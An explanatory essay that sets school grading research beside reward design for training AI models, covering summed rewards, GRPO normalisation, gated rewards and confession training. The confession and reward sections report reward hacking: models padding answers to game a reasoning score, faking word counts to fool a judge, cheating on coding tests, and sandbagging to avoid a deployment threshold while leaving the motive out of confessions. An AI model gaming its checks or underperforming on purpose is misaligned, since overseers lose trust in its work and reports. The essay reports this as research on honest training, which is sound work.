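Benedict announced its weights, but teachers often combine marks with little guidance from their school or district, and Brookhart and colleagues found that the weights can differ a great deal between teachers in the same school. This mixture of achievement, effort, behaviour, improvement and attitude is usually called "hodgepodge" grading. In one survey they review, 90 percent of 107 middle and high school teachers counted effort, 75 percent attendance or participation, and 40 percent classroom behaviour. *Standards Based Grading* (2023) puts non-academic factors at about 20 percent of a teacher's grade calculation, while ASCD's *The Problem with Traditional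 Grading Systems* puts them at up to 50 percent.

Across a century of studies, grades have typically correlated about 0.5 with standardised test scores. The two measures therefore share about 25 percent of their variation, which is the square of the correlation. Not all of the other 75 percent is effort and behaviour, because some of it is error in both measures and some comes from material that a course covers and a test does not.

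Brookhart and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Kelly of 1,653 students in grades six to eight. Students who engaged seriously with the work went on to get higher grades, but going through the motions was not linked to higher grades, which suggests that teachers do not simply reward looking busy. Counting classwork may even make a grade a better guide to attainment. In *The Accuracies of Assessment-based Grading Compared with Total-points Grading Practices*, Winter (2019) calculated two grades for each of 56 eighth graders from the same records. The traditional total-points grades matched a standardised mathematics test more closely than the grades based on assessments. The sample is small, but the result makes sense if homework marks provide extra evidence of what a student knows.

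### The case for separate marks

In standards-based grading, teachers grade students against stated learning goals, such as adding fractions, and report work habits and behaviour separately. ASCD's *Standards Based Grading a Rose by Any Other Name* uses late work as an example. Punctuality matters, but if a teacher takes points off a late essay, a parent may think the essay was worse than it was. Education Week (2025) describes a report card that schools in Bethlehem piloted in 2022. Academic marks determine the grade average, and a separate rubric covers responsibility and engagement. The two students with 77 would look quite different on such a card.

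Defenders of combined grades reply that persistence is worth measuring because it helps students succeed later. Grades do predict graduation and success in college better than test scores, according to Brookhart and colleagues, who suggest this may be because grades reflect persistence as well as achievement. EdTech Chronicle's *The SAT Debate Shows We Need to Rethink High School GPA* disputes that grades predict better, quoting the journalist David Leonhardt, who considers test scores "more reliable than high school grades". The article suggests that grades looked like the better predictor only because colleges admitted so few students without good ones. That explanation is doubtful because when nearly everyone in a sample has good grades, grades usually look like a weaker predictor than they are.

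Even if grades predict better, that is a reason to record persistence but not to merge it with knowledge in one mark. A university that receives both marks can weight them in whatever way predicts best, and an employer can choose different weights. If they receive only a combined mark, such as 77, neither can work out the two separate marks.

A better argument for combining marks is that students may stop doing work that doesn't count towards their grade. *Changes in K-12 Grading Research Since 2016* (Brookhart, 2026) describes two groups who took geometry with the same teacher. The group whose homework made up 15 percent of the grade completed more of it and did better in exams than the group graded only on exams. Students at a school with standards-based grading also had lower scores on the ACT, a college entrance test, than students at a similar school with traditional grading. Neither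 comparison was randomised. In the one large randomised trial that Brookhart found, with 2,736 ninth graders, basing mathematics grades on proficiency and letting students retake assessments raised their scores on end-of-course tests. But the trial did not isolate the effect of separate marks for work habits. Separate marks clearly give readers more information, but their effect on learning remains uncertain.

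### Adding rewards together

AI developers also want several things at once, such as answers that are correct, short and in the right format. A common approach is to score each quality and add up the results:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the component scores and $w_1$ to $w_n$ their weights. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that in standard group-relative training the advantage depends only on this sum. Training therefore treats two attempts with the same total the same way, even if their component scores differ, as with the two students who got 77.

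Combined rewards, like combined marks, let gains on one component make up for weakness on another. A model can therefore raise its total reward by improving on an easy component while neglecting a hard one. This can happen without planning, because the model's random attempts succeed more often at the easy component, so training reinforces that first.

Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on primary-school mathematics. One copy earned its reward for a correct final answer, plus a small bonus for format. Another earned a weighted sum of four scores: closeness to the right answer, confidence in its own text, signs of good reasoning, and agreement between reasoning and answer. After training, the first copy solved 40 of 100 test problems and the second solved 28. The second copy's confidence rose quickly during training, but training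 did not improve its correctness as readily. The reasoning score was also easy to game, because it counted length, mathematical symbols and words that mark steps, such as "first" and "second", which a model could write without any real logic.

This is weak evidence by itself. Sahoo ran each version once, so part of the 12-point gap could be luck. The summed reward also gave partial credit for near misses, which could explain some of the gap.

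Sahoo's sum is a crude form of rubric reward, which scores an answer against a list of criteria and combines the results. In schools, according to Brookhart, meta-analyses find that rubrics improve achievement and self-regulation. But a student can read each criterion and learn what good work looks like, whereas the optimiser usually gets only the total, so a rubric reward depends heavily on its weights. Wang and colleagues used a separate set of problems to search for the best weights for their three reasoning scores, and settled on 0.1 for confidence, 0.2 for relevance and 0.7 for coherence. But when they used the scores to pick among Llama's finished responses, they got a correct answer only about one percentage point more often with these weights than with equal ones.

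### Normalising the total or each part

GRPO divides the gap between each attempt's score and the group's average by the group's standard deviation. This is called normalising, and it puts groups with widely and narrowly spread scores on the same scale. With several rewards, a developer can normalise the total or normalise each component before adding them:

$$A_j^{\text{total}} = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)} \qquad\qquad A_j^{\text{parts}} = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{jk} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{sd}(r_k)}$$

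where $j$ is the attempt and $k$ the component. In the invented example below, a model makes four attempts at a problem and earns 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for a short one. The last column shows a third design, in which a short answer earns its point only if it is also correct.

| Attempt | Correct | Short | Total | Advantage, total normalised | Advantage, each part normalised | Advantage, short counts only if correct |
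|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 | +1.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 | −0.58 |

Normalising the total gives the only correct answer the same advantage as each of the two short wrong ones, but normalising each part separately puts the correct answer ahead. This is because a success counts for more when it is rarer in the group, and only one of the four attempts was correct while two were short.

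*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes two other problems with normalising the total. If one component runs from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, the first determines nearly all of the result. If the components conflict, normalising can turn a tiny difference between totals into a large one. Suppose one attempt scores 0.90 for accuracy and 0.10 for brevity, and another scores 0.10 and 0.91. Their totals are 1.00 and 1.01, but in a group of two, normalising turns these into −1 and +1.

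Normalising each part can also magnify trivial differences. If a judge of style gives four answers 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51, normalising turns these scores into −1, +1, −1 and +1. A difference that may be noise in the judge's scores then counts as much as a real difference in length.

Experiments so far favour normalising each part, though the gains are modest. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on models learning to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct format. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, normalising each part raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 percent, averaged over five runs. When they normalised the total without dividing by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. In a programming experiment with three rewards, normalising each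 part left the share of passed tests almost unchanged but reduced bugs and overlong answers on all four benchmarks. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains models for both accuracy and speed, reports that normalising each part leaves fewer pairs of attempts with nearly identical advantages.

### Making one reward depend on another

Attempts B and C are wrong but still have a positive advantage when each part is normalised. Liu and colleagues had this problem when they rewarded models for solving mathematics problems and for staying under 4,000 tokens. With either method, a small model reached nearly full marks for length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell at first. In a larger model, cutting the weight on length to three quarters or half made little difference to how often answers exceeded the limit.

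Giving the model the length reward only when its answer was correct helped more. This rule, called a gate, is in the table's last column. The next table shows results for the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Total normalised | 50.2% | 2.1% |
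| Each part normalised | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Total normalised, with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Each part normalised, with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, training made answers much shorter but less accurate. With the gate and separate normalisation, accuracy rose slightly and most answers still met the limit. The differences in accuracy are small, and a year's AIME has only 30 problems. On four other mathematics tests, adding the gate to separate normalisation changed accuracy by less than two points.

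A college could use a gate too, by counting effort only for students who pass the test. If the pass mark were 60, the student with 95 for effort and 50 for knowledge would get 20 instead of 77. That would stop a high effort mark from hiding a lack of knowledge, but it would also take the reward away from the students Benedict most wanted to encourage. Gates have a similar weakness in AI training, because a model that never solves a problem gets nothing to learn from.

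### Rewarding an honest confession

Sometimes a developer needs two rewards to be independent. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a request, the model writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. The answer is rewarded for the usual mixture of qualities, including correctness, helpfulness and safety. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

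*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might work even when the judge is sometimes wrong. In its example, a model faces a hard programming task. An honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, and a cheat has a 50 percent chance of fooling the evaluator, so training favours cheating. Suppose the confession judge also accepts a false denial half the time. An honest admission is easier to support, because the model can show exactly how it cheated. If the judge accepts admissions 90 percent of the time (an invented figure), a model that cheats earns an average of 1.4 points (0.5 + 0.9) if it admits cheating and 1.0 (0.5 + 0.5) if it denies it.

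The task reward has to be kept separate from the reward for confessing. If the developer cancelled the task reward whenever the model confessed, confessing would earn 0.9 and denying would earn 1.0, so training would favour denial. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning created much the same incentive.

OpenAI tested the idea by training a model with a weak judge that scored both the answer and the confession. The task was to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. Yet the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

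Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, that share would be about 22 percent. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to genuine confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

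In a small independent replication, the blogger abhishuoza trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the word-counting task, and its confessions also became more honest. In tests on several other models, most incorrect confessions disappeared when the prompt made the model count every word first, which suggests that they were often counting errors rather than dishonesty. But when a prompt told the trained model to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it reported only about 3 percent of its failures.

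Confessions also have limits. In a later training run, Barak and colleagues found that confessions became more candid on most tests but apparently less candid on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In many of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a threshold that would have stopped its deployment. A confession may also leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. Rewarding confessions does not make cheating less attractive either. In the programming example, cheating still earns 0.5 for the task and an honest attempt earns 0.1, and the model can earn the honesty reward either way.

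### Why an update has to combine the rewards

A report card can keep marks apart indefinitely because different people use them. A university can look at the knowledge mark and a tutor at attendance, and nobody has to decide how much one is worth in terms of the other. A training update has to decide, because a model has one set of parameters and each step can move them in only one direction. For confession training, a simplified update is:

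$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\bigl[A_{\text{answer}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{answer}) + \lambda\,A_{\text{confession}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{confession})\bigr]$$

Each advantage applies only to its own output, so a reward for admitting a cheat does not directly make the cheating answer more likely. But both terms change the same parameters, so training on confessions may still affect answers indirectly. The developer also has to choose $\lambda$, the weight of the confession, even if only by leaving it at 1. When both rewards concern the same output, as with correctness and length, the developer cannot separate them this way and needs a gate or separate stages of training.

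Training in separate stages lets each update serve a single goal, but a later stage can undo what an earlier one taught. Sahoo tried shifting gradually from the four-part reward to the correctness reward in one run, and in the opposite direction in another. Both models solved 33 of the 100 test problems, fewer than the model trained on the correctness reward throughout. A developer who trains in stages has to keep testing for the earlier skill, whereas a student's knowledge mark from last year stays on her record whatever she does this year.

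## Choosing the standard of comparison

A teacher who returns a test with six out of ten can truthfully tell the pupil that he passed, that he scored below the class average, or that he doubled his last score. Falko Rheinberg distinguished the three standards behind these comments and argued that pupils draw different conclusions from each.

### Comparing pupils with their own past

Most pupils learn something over a year, so a teacher who compares each pupil with that pupil's own past mostly sees improvement and finds more to praise than to criticise. The ranking within a class barely changes, even when everyone improves. A teacher who compares pupils with one another therefore sees the same children at the bottom each term, and tends to attribute this to something permanent. Rheinberg expected pupils of the first teacher to conclude that ability grows with work, and pupils of the second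 to conclude that it is fixed.

The early experiments that Dickhäuser and colleagues review support him, but weakly. Krug and Lecybyl asked one teacher to use the individual standard in one class and the social standard in another for six weeks. Pupils in the first class raised their hands more often and performed better. But two classes can differ for many reasons, and the design cannot show whether the individual standard helped or the social one did harm. In Krampen's six-month experiment, teachers commented on written exams using a different standard in each of three groups. Weak pupils expected clearly less improvement than average pupils after social comments, and the gap was smaller after individual comments. These studies assigned whole classes to a standard but analysed the pupils as separate cases, which can make an ordinary difference between classes look like an effect.

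Dickhäuser and colleagues avoided that error in their own study. They followed 1,641 pupils in 69 mathematics classes at German academic secondary schools for 21 months, starting at about age ten. Each year, pupils' confidence in their mathematical ability fell by about a third of a standard deviation, and their belief that they could improve it fell by nearly half a standard deviation. Both fell more slowly in classes whose teachers favoured the individual standard, and faster where teachers favoured the social one. Social comparison lowered confidence most among pupils who had arrived with poor grades, and neither raised nor lowered it among pupils with good grades.

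The researchers did not assign the standards, though. They asked pupils what their teacher counted as a good result. Pupils in the same class often disagreed, and differences between classes accounted for only 4 to 6 percent of the variation in their answers. The study also measured beliefs about ability, so it does not show that anyone learned more mathematics.

Fischbach, Brunner and colleagues (2015) did measure learning, in older pupils. Their paper, *Die Bezugsnormorientierung von Mathematiklehrkräften am Ende der Sekundarstufe I*, used data on 2,465 students and 106 teachers in grades nine and ten from COACTIV, a German study of mathematics teachers. They measured each teacher's preferred standard in several ways, and the measures agreed only modestly. The effects on motivation and achievement were small, mostly not significant, and varied with the measure and the school track. The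 individual standard may matter more at age ten than at fifteen, or the earlier result may partly reflect how pupils rate teachers they like. The evidence gives teachers a modest reason to comment on progress, especially to weak pupils, but no good reason to expect higher attainment from it.

### Points for beating an expected score

In the late 1970s Robert Slavin of Johns Hopkins University turned the individual standard into a scoring scheme called individual learning expectations. The scheme rested on his theory, described in Oickle's *A Comparison of Individual and Team Learning* (1980), that for a reward of a given value, students work harder the more their effort raises their chance of getting it. An example with invented numbers shows why an ordinary A might motivate almost nobody.

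| Student and reward | Chance with full effort | Chance with little effort | Gained by effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, A for 90 percent | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| Strong student, A for 90 percent | 98% | 90% | 8 points |
| Either student, reward for beating own expected score | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

The weak student will almost certainly miss the A and the strong one will almost certainly get it, so neither gains much by working. A personal target that each could either reach or miss gives both more reason to work.

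In Slavin's scheme, a pretest sets each student's goal, and the student earns points according to how later quiz scores compare with it. The goal shifts gradually if the student keeps beating or missing it. (This also gives students a reason to do badly on the pretest, a weakness of growth scores in general.)

Oickle tested the scheme for ten weeks with 1,031 students in 42 English classes at four Maryland middle schools. In some classes, students earned points individually, and a class newsletter named those with the most. Other classes combined the same points into team scores. Control classes took the same quizzes but received only a percentage. Compared with the controls, students with individual goals gained in self-esteem at one school and in achievement at another. The achievement gain appeared on a standardised English test but not on the test written for the unit. With several measures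 at four schools, chance could produce a couple of positive results. The control classes also had no newsletter, so even a real gain could have come from public recognition rather than the individual goals.

### Demanding teachers and lenient ones

The evidence that demanding standards help is much larger. *High Grading Standards Improve Student Performance* (Figlio and Lucas, 2004) studied nearly every pupil in grades three to five in a Florida school district over four years. Florida's state test had five levels designed to match the letter grades from A to F, so the gap between a teacher's grades and the pupils' test levels showed how generously the teacher graded. Teachers usually graded very generously, and only 9 percent of pupils with an A reached the top level. Figlio and Lucas measured learning with a second, national test and compared the same pupils' progress as they moved between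 tougher and easier graders. Moving from a low-standards teacher to a high-standards one was associated with more than half a year's extra progress in reading and mathematics.

Some of this may have come from parents. From a survey of families with children in both fourth and fifth grade, Figlio and Lucas estimated that parents spent 60 percent more time helping a child whose teacher was at the 75th percentile of grading strictness than a sibling whose teacher was at the 25th. But parents rated the stricter teachers slightly lower.

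In *Making the Grade*, Gershenson, Holt and Tyner (2022) found smaller benefits among 365,004 algebra students in North Carolina. They counted a teacher as strict if the teacher's students scored higher on the state's algebra test than other students with the same grades. They calculated this from the teacher's students in other years so that current students wouldn't affect the measure. Students whose teacher was one standard deviation stricter than average scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher. Some of the gain lasted into later mathematics courses, and the researchers found no group of students whom strict grading harmed.

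These studies leave out students who respond to a hard course by dropping out of school. In *Easy A's, Less Pay*, Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) followed high school students in Los Angeles and Maryland and distinguished two kinds of leniency. One is giving higher grades on average than students' test scores and other characteristics would predict. The other is turning an F into a pass.

Average leniency harmed students. Those whose mathematics and English teachers were one standard deviation more lenient scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower on tests the next year. They were also less likely to finish high school, by 0.8 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.1 in Maryland. In Maryland, where the data extend into working life, they were less likely to enrol in college and earned less. The loss to each student is small, but the researchers estimate that one such teacher reduces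 the total lifetime earnings of a single year's students by $213,872.

Leniency at the pass mark had no effect on later test scores. It raised high school graduation by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, mainly among students with weak records, and reduced the share who repeated a year. However, fewer students went on to bachelor's degrees. The pattern still fits Slavin's reasoning. A demanding standard for an A gives many students something to work towards, but missing a demanding pass mark can end a struggling student's schooling.

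None of these researchers assigned grading standards at random. In both places that Denning and colleagues studied, lenient graders also tended to be less effective at raising test scores, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the grades from that of the teaching. But three research teams, using different states, ages and measures, all found that students learn less from lenient graders, which is better evidence than there is for the individual standard.

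These studies compare strict grading with lenient grading, so they don't show that fixed standards work better than individual ones. Figlio and Lucas also note that grades varied much less between classes than test results did, so a pupil's grade depended partly on classmates and not only on a fixed standard. This may explain why strict teachers most helped strong pupils in weak classes, who could otherwise have got an A for little work, and weak pupils in strong classes, who risked a bad grade. A teacher can also use both a fixed and an individual standard, by grading against a demanding fixed criterion and commenting on how far the pupil has come.

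### Why subtracting a baseline changes no goal

Slavin's points compare a result with an expectation, much as the advantage in AI training does. The effect is quite different, though, because subtracting an expected score from a model's reward leaves the average update exactly as it was. The proof takes one line. For a prompt $x$, the baseline $b(x)$ contributes $b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, with a minus sign, to the update for a response $y$. Averaged over all the responses the model might give, this is

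$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; b(x)\sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

The first step uses $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. The second uses the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline can move outside the sum only because it is the same for every response.

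The purpose of a baseline is to make individual updates less erratic. Take the model with one parameter and two possible answers again, this time with a 50 percent chance of each, and suppose a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one 9. The direction term is +0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. With a learning rate of 1, the steps are:

| Baseline | Step after a right answer | Step after a wrong answer | Average step |
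|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | −4.5 | +0.25 |
| 9.5 (the expected score) | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 100 | −45 | +45.5 | +0.25 |

The average change to the model is the same in every row. With no baseline, individual attempts move the model back and forth, and it makes progress only over many attempts. With the expected score as the baseline, every attempt moves it the right way by the same amount. A badly chosen baseline makes the swings worse but does not change what the model is learning to do.

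Students don't average their marks over thousands of attempts like this. A strong student who scores 90, as expected, and gets a mark of zero may stop trying. She may also notice that a good score now will raise her goal later. Comparison with classmates also gives her a reason not to help them. Suppose her mark is her score minus the average of the other 29 students in her class. If she helps a classmate gain 10 points, that average rises by 10/29, and her own mark falls by about 0.34. In a class of two, her mark would fall by the full 10 points. With a fixed criterion, helping would not lower her mark. A model's separate attempts at a problem cannot help or hinder one another in this way as long as a checker marks each one on its own.

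### How GRPO compares a group of attempts

To use the expected score as a baseline, a training program has to estimate it. Older methods train a second network to predict it. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, uses the group's average instead. One round works as follows:

1. The program draws a group of answers to one problem from the current policy, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
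3. The program calculates the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. It subtracts the mean from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. This is the answer's advantage, and it applies to every token in the answer.
5. The optimiser uses these advantages to update the model. The method limits how much one update can reinforce a change in a token's probability, and a penalty usually keeps the model close to an earlier version.

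The group mean is calculated as a social standard, like a class average, but every score in it comes from the same model. It therefore estimates how well that model currently does on this problem, which makes it close to an individual standard in meaning.

The proof requires a baseline that does not depend on the answer. The group mean does depend on it, because it includes the answer's own reward, but this is harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the mean reward of a group of $G$ answers gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the mean reward of the *other* answers. In a group of eight, every advantage is seven eighths of what it would otherwise be, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

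Dividing by the standard deviation, however, enlarges the advantage of a rare right answer. When a share $\bar r$ of the answers is right, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\bar r(1-\bar r)}$, so it is 0.3 for a group with 10 percent right. A right answer in that group has an advantage of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 before the division and 0.9/0.3 = 3 after it.

| Right answers in group | Standard deviation | Right answer, undivided | Wrong answer, undivided | Right answer, divided | Wrong answer, divided |
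|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.3 | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.33 | −3.00 |

Even without the division, a rare success counts for more than a common one. The division multiplies every advantage by 2 in the evenly split group and by 3.33 in the other two, so very hard and very easy problems gain weight relative to problems of medium difficulty.

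### What the division does to hard and easy problems

Even with the extra weight, extreme problems are not the most influential ones. Bay and Yearick prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, a group's whole GRPO update equals the standard deviation times a contrast between its right and wrong answers. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the update equals the square of the standard deviation times the same contrast. If the contrast is equally strong, a group with 10 percent right answers has 60 percent of the influence of an evenly split group under GRPO (0.3/0.5), and 36 percent without the division (0.09/0.25).

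Dividing by the standard deviation does change the goal, however. Training would otherwise increase the average success rate $p$, but with this division and large groups, it increases the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. On that scale, raising a problem's success rate from 5 to 10 percent or from 90 to 95 percent counts nearly twice as much as raising it from 50 to 55 percent, even though a problem at 90 percent has much less left to gain.

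Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often a version of Meta's Llama solved each one. They calculated that, with very large groups, problems with a success rate below 10 or above 90 percent would get 13.9 percent of the total influence without the division and 24.7 percent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent. In the same simulation, the quarter of problems that had been hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 99 percent with the division and 88 percent without it. But each simulated problem had a single parameter of its own, so, unlike in a real model, practice on one could not help or harm another.

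Liu, Chen and colleagues, who found that dividing by length encourages long wrong answers, also recommended not dividing by the standard deviation of each problem's scores. Dropping this second division is the natural choice for a developer who cares about average accuracy. A developer who cares most about problems the model can hardly solve has a reason to keep it, though it gives just as much extra weight to problems the model has nearly mastered.

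### Groups that teach nothing

When all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts will all get the same reward is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem with a 10 percent success rate and eight attempts, that is 43 percent. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, 44 percent of groups of eight would have identical rewards. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17 percent but require eight times as many attempts per problem. Most of that 17 percent comes from the 11 percent of problems that Llama solved either every time or never in 64 recorded attempts, and larger groups might not help with those.

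A student who fails every question learns that the work is not good enough. A fixed standard can give a model a similar signal. With a constant baseline of 0.5, each wrong answer in an all-wrong group has an advantage of −0.5, and the update makes all of them less likely. By the proof above, this baseline is as correct on average as the group mean. But the update only moves the model away from the wrong answers it gave, without showing it a right one.

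Training can therefore stall when problems are too easy or too hard. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, tracked a small mathematics model through GRPO training. The model soon mastered the easy problems and then learned almost nothing more from them. It improved slowly on the hard ones because it had to come across a right answer before it could learn from one. The researchers then gave extra attempts and weight to the problems in between, and report better results than GRPO on twelve benchmarks. This resembles Slavin's idea that a reward works best when success is neither hopeless nor certain, but Slavin's reason is that students otherwise see no point in trying, whereas the model has no contrast to learn from when its attempts all succeed or all fail.

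A common remedy, used in a method called DAPO, is to discard unanimous groups and draw others in their place. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, point out that the remaining groups are not typical. Suppose the true success rate is 10 percent and each group has eight answers. Once the groups with no right answer are discarded, the average success rate in the rest is about 17.6 percent. The baseline is therefore too high for a hard problem like this one, and it is too low for easy problems.

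The paper's title overstates the problem. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the baseline is correct on average when the unanimous groups are included. A right answer to the hard problem has an expected advantage of 0.79 instead of 0.9, but the harmless factor of seven eighths accounts for almost all of that difference. Their remedy is still interesting because it adds a comparison with the model's own past to the comparison within the group. They keep a running estimate of the model's accuracy over past batches, use it to judge how hard each problem is, and adjust the weights accordingly. This improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks.

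### When the answers compete with each other

So far, each answer's reward has depended on that answer alone, but developers sometimes want it to depend on the whole group. For example, reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat the same answer, so a developer might add a bonus for answers that differ from the others in the group. Each answer then affects the other answers' rewards, so the proof no longer applies.

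*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) shows what happens instead. Changing one answer can change both its own reward and the rewards of the others in its group. To raise the group's average reward, training has to count both effects in full. The paper's theorem shows that GRPO gives the effect on the others a weight of $-1/(K-1)$ in a group of $K$, or −1 in a group of two, so it favours answers that lower the others' rewards. The formula matches the class of 30, where the student lost 1/29 of a point for every point she helped a classmate gain.

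Matching public opinion is a good illustration. Suppose 60 percent of a country's adults choose A on a survey question and 40 percent choose B, and a developer wants a model to answer in the same proportions. Gao and colleagues use a reward equal to twice the answer's share among real people, minus the fraction of the other answers in the group that are identical to it. With two answers per group, the possibilities are:

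| Answers drawn | Rewards | Advantages under GRPO | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 1.2, 0.8 | +0.2, −0.2 | 2.0 |
| B and B | −0.2, −0.2 | 0, 0 | −0.4 |

The mixed pair earns by far the most, as the developer intended. But GRPO uses only the differences in reward within each pair. When the answers match, the model learns nothing, and when they differ, the update always favours A. The model therefore ends up answering A every time, even though the reward penalises repetition.

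Gao and colleagues' corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with what it adds to the whole group. Slavin's team version had a similar aim for students. Each team had four or five students, both strong and weak, whose points were added together, so helping a teammate raised a student's own team score. At all four of Oickle's schools, students in the team classes named more friends after the trial than before, but students in the other classes did not.

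The researchers compared the methods by training a 9-billion-parameter model on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the answers people gave in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The table shows the squared error between its answers and the real ones on 510 new questions, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Training | 2 answers per group | 4 answers | 8 answers |
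|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The error was 0.20 before training, so GRPO with two answers made the model much worse. On 97 percent of the test items, at least nine in ten of the trained model's answers were the same. Training without any group baseline reduced the error to 0.13, so in this case the standard of comparison did more harm than good. Larger groups reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because GRPO's negative weight shrinks towards zero as the group grows and never becomes positive.

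A developer can sometimes compensate by increasing the bonus. With four answers per group, GRPO keeps only a third of the intended weight of a simple bonus for differing, so tripling the bonus restores the intended weight. With two answers per group, increasing the bonus doesn't help because GRPO removes it entirely. A larger bonus also can't fix GRPO when the reward multiplies an answer's quality by how much it differs from the others.

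Gao and colleagues tested that kind of reward on open-ended requests, with two answers per group. The untrained model gave an average of 4.3 distinct answers out of ten to the same request. GRPO reduced this to 2.7, and Team-GRPO raised it to 4.6. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 seven times out of ten. However, its first answer to a request scored higher for quality, at 9.0 against 8.5, so a user who reads only one answer might reasonably prefer the GRPO model.

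Team-GRPO would also be the wrong choice when answers are meant to compete. Suppose a judge compares every pair of answers in a group, and each answer's reward is the share of the others that it beats. Each win for one answer is a loss for another, so the group's total reward is always the same. Team-GRPO trains the model only to raise that total, so the model would learn nothing. GRPO would still make the winning answers more likely, which is what the developer wants here.

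## Rewarding improvement without rewarding a poor start

A teacher who judges pupils against their own past needs a way to measure progress. The simplest growth score is a gain score, the later result minus the earlier one. But a 12-point gain may be a lot from one starting level and little from another, so schools also compare pupils with others who started at a similar level. A value-added score is the later score minus the score that a statistical model predicts from earlier results. A growth percentile is the percentage of pupils with similar earlier results who now score lower than the pupil being measured. The figures below are invented.

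| Pupil | Last year | This year | Gain | Average this year for pupils with the same score last year | Value added | Growth percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 52 | +12 | 55 | −3 | 35 |
| Second | 80 | 86 | +6 | 83 | +3 | 70 |

The first pupil gained twice as many points as the second but made less progress than most pupils who had started at 40.

Value-added scores and growth percentiles are often used to judge educators. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, list value-added models and combined growth percentiles among the scores behind decisions such as performance pay. They also repeat the education scholar Richard Elmore's principle that a school should be held accountable only for the value it adds. A school whose pupils arrive far behind can do well on such a measure, but could not if the state looked only at final scores.

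### Noise that looks like growth

Every test score contains some luck, and a gain score contains the luck of two tests. Suppose four pupils would each average six out of ten, and none of them learns anything between two tests. Luck moves each score up or down by two points.

| Pupil | First test | Second test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| C | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 0 |

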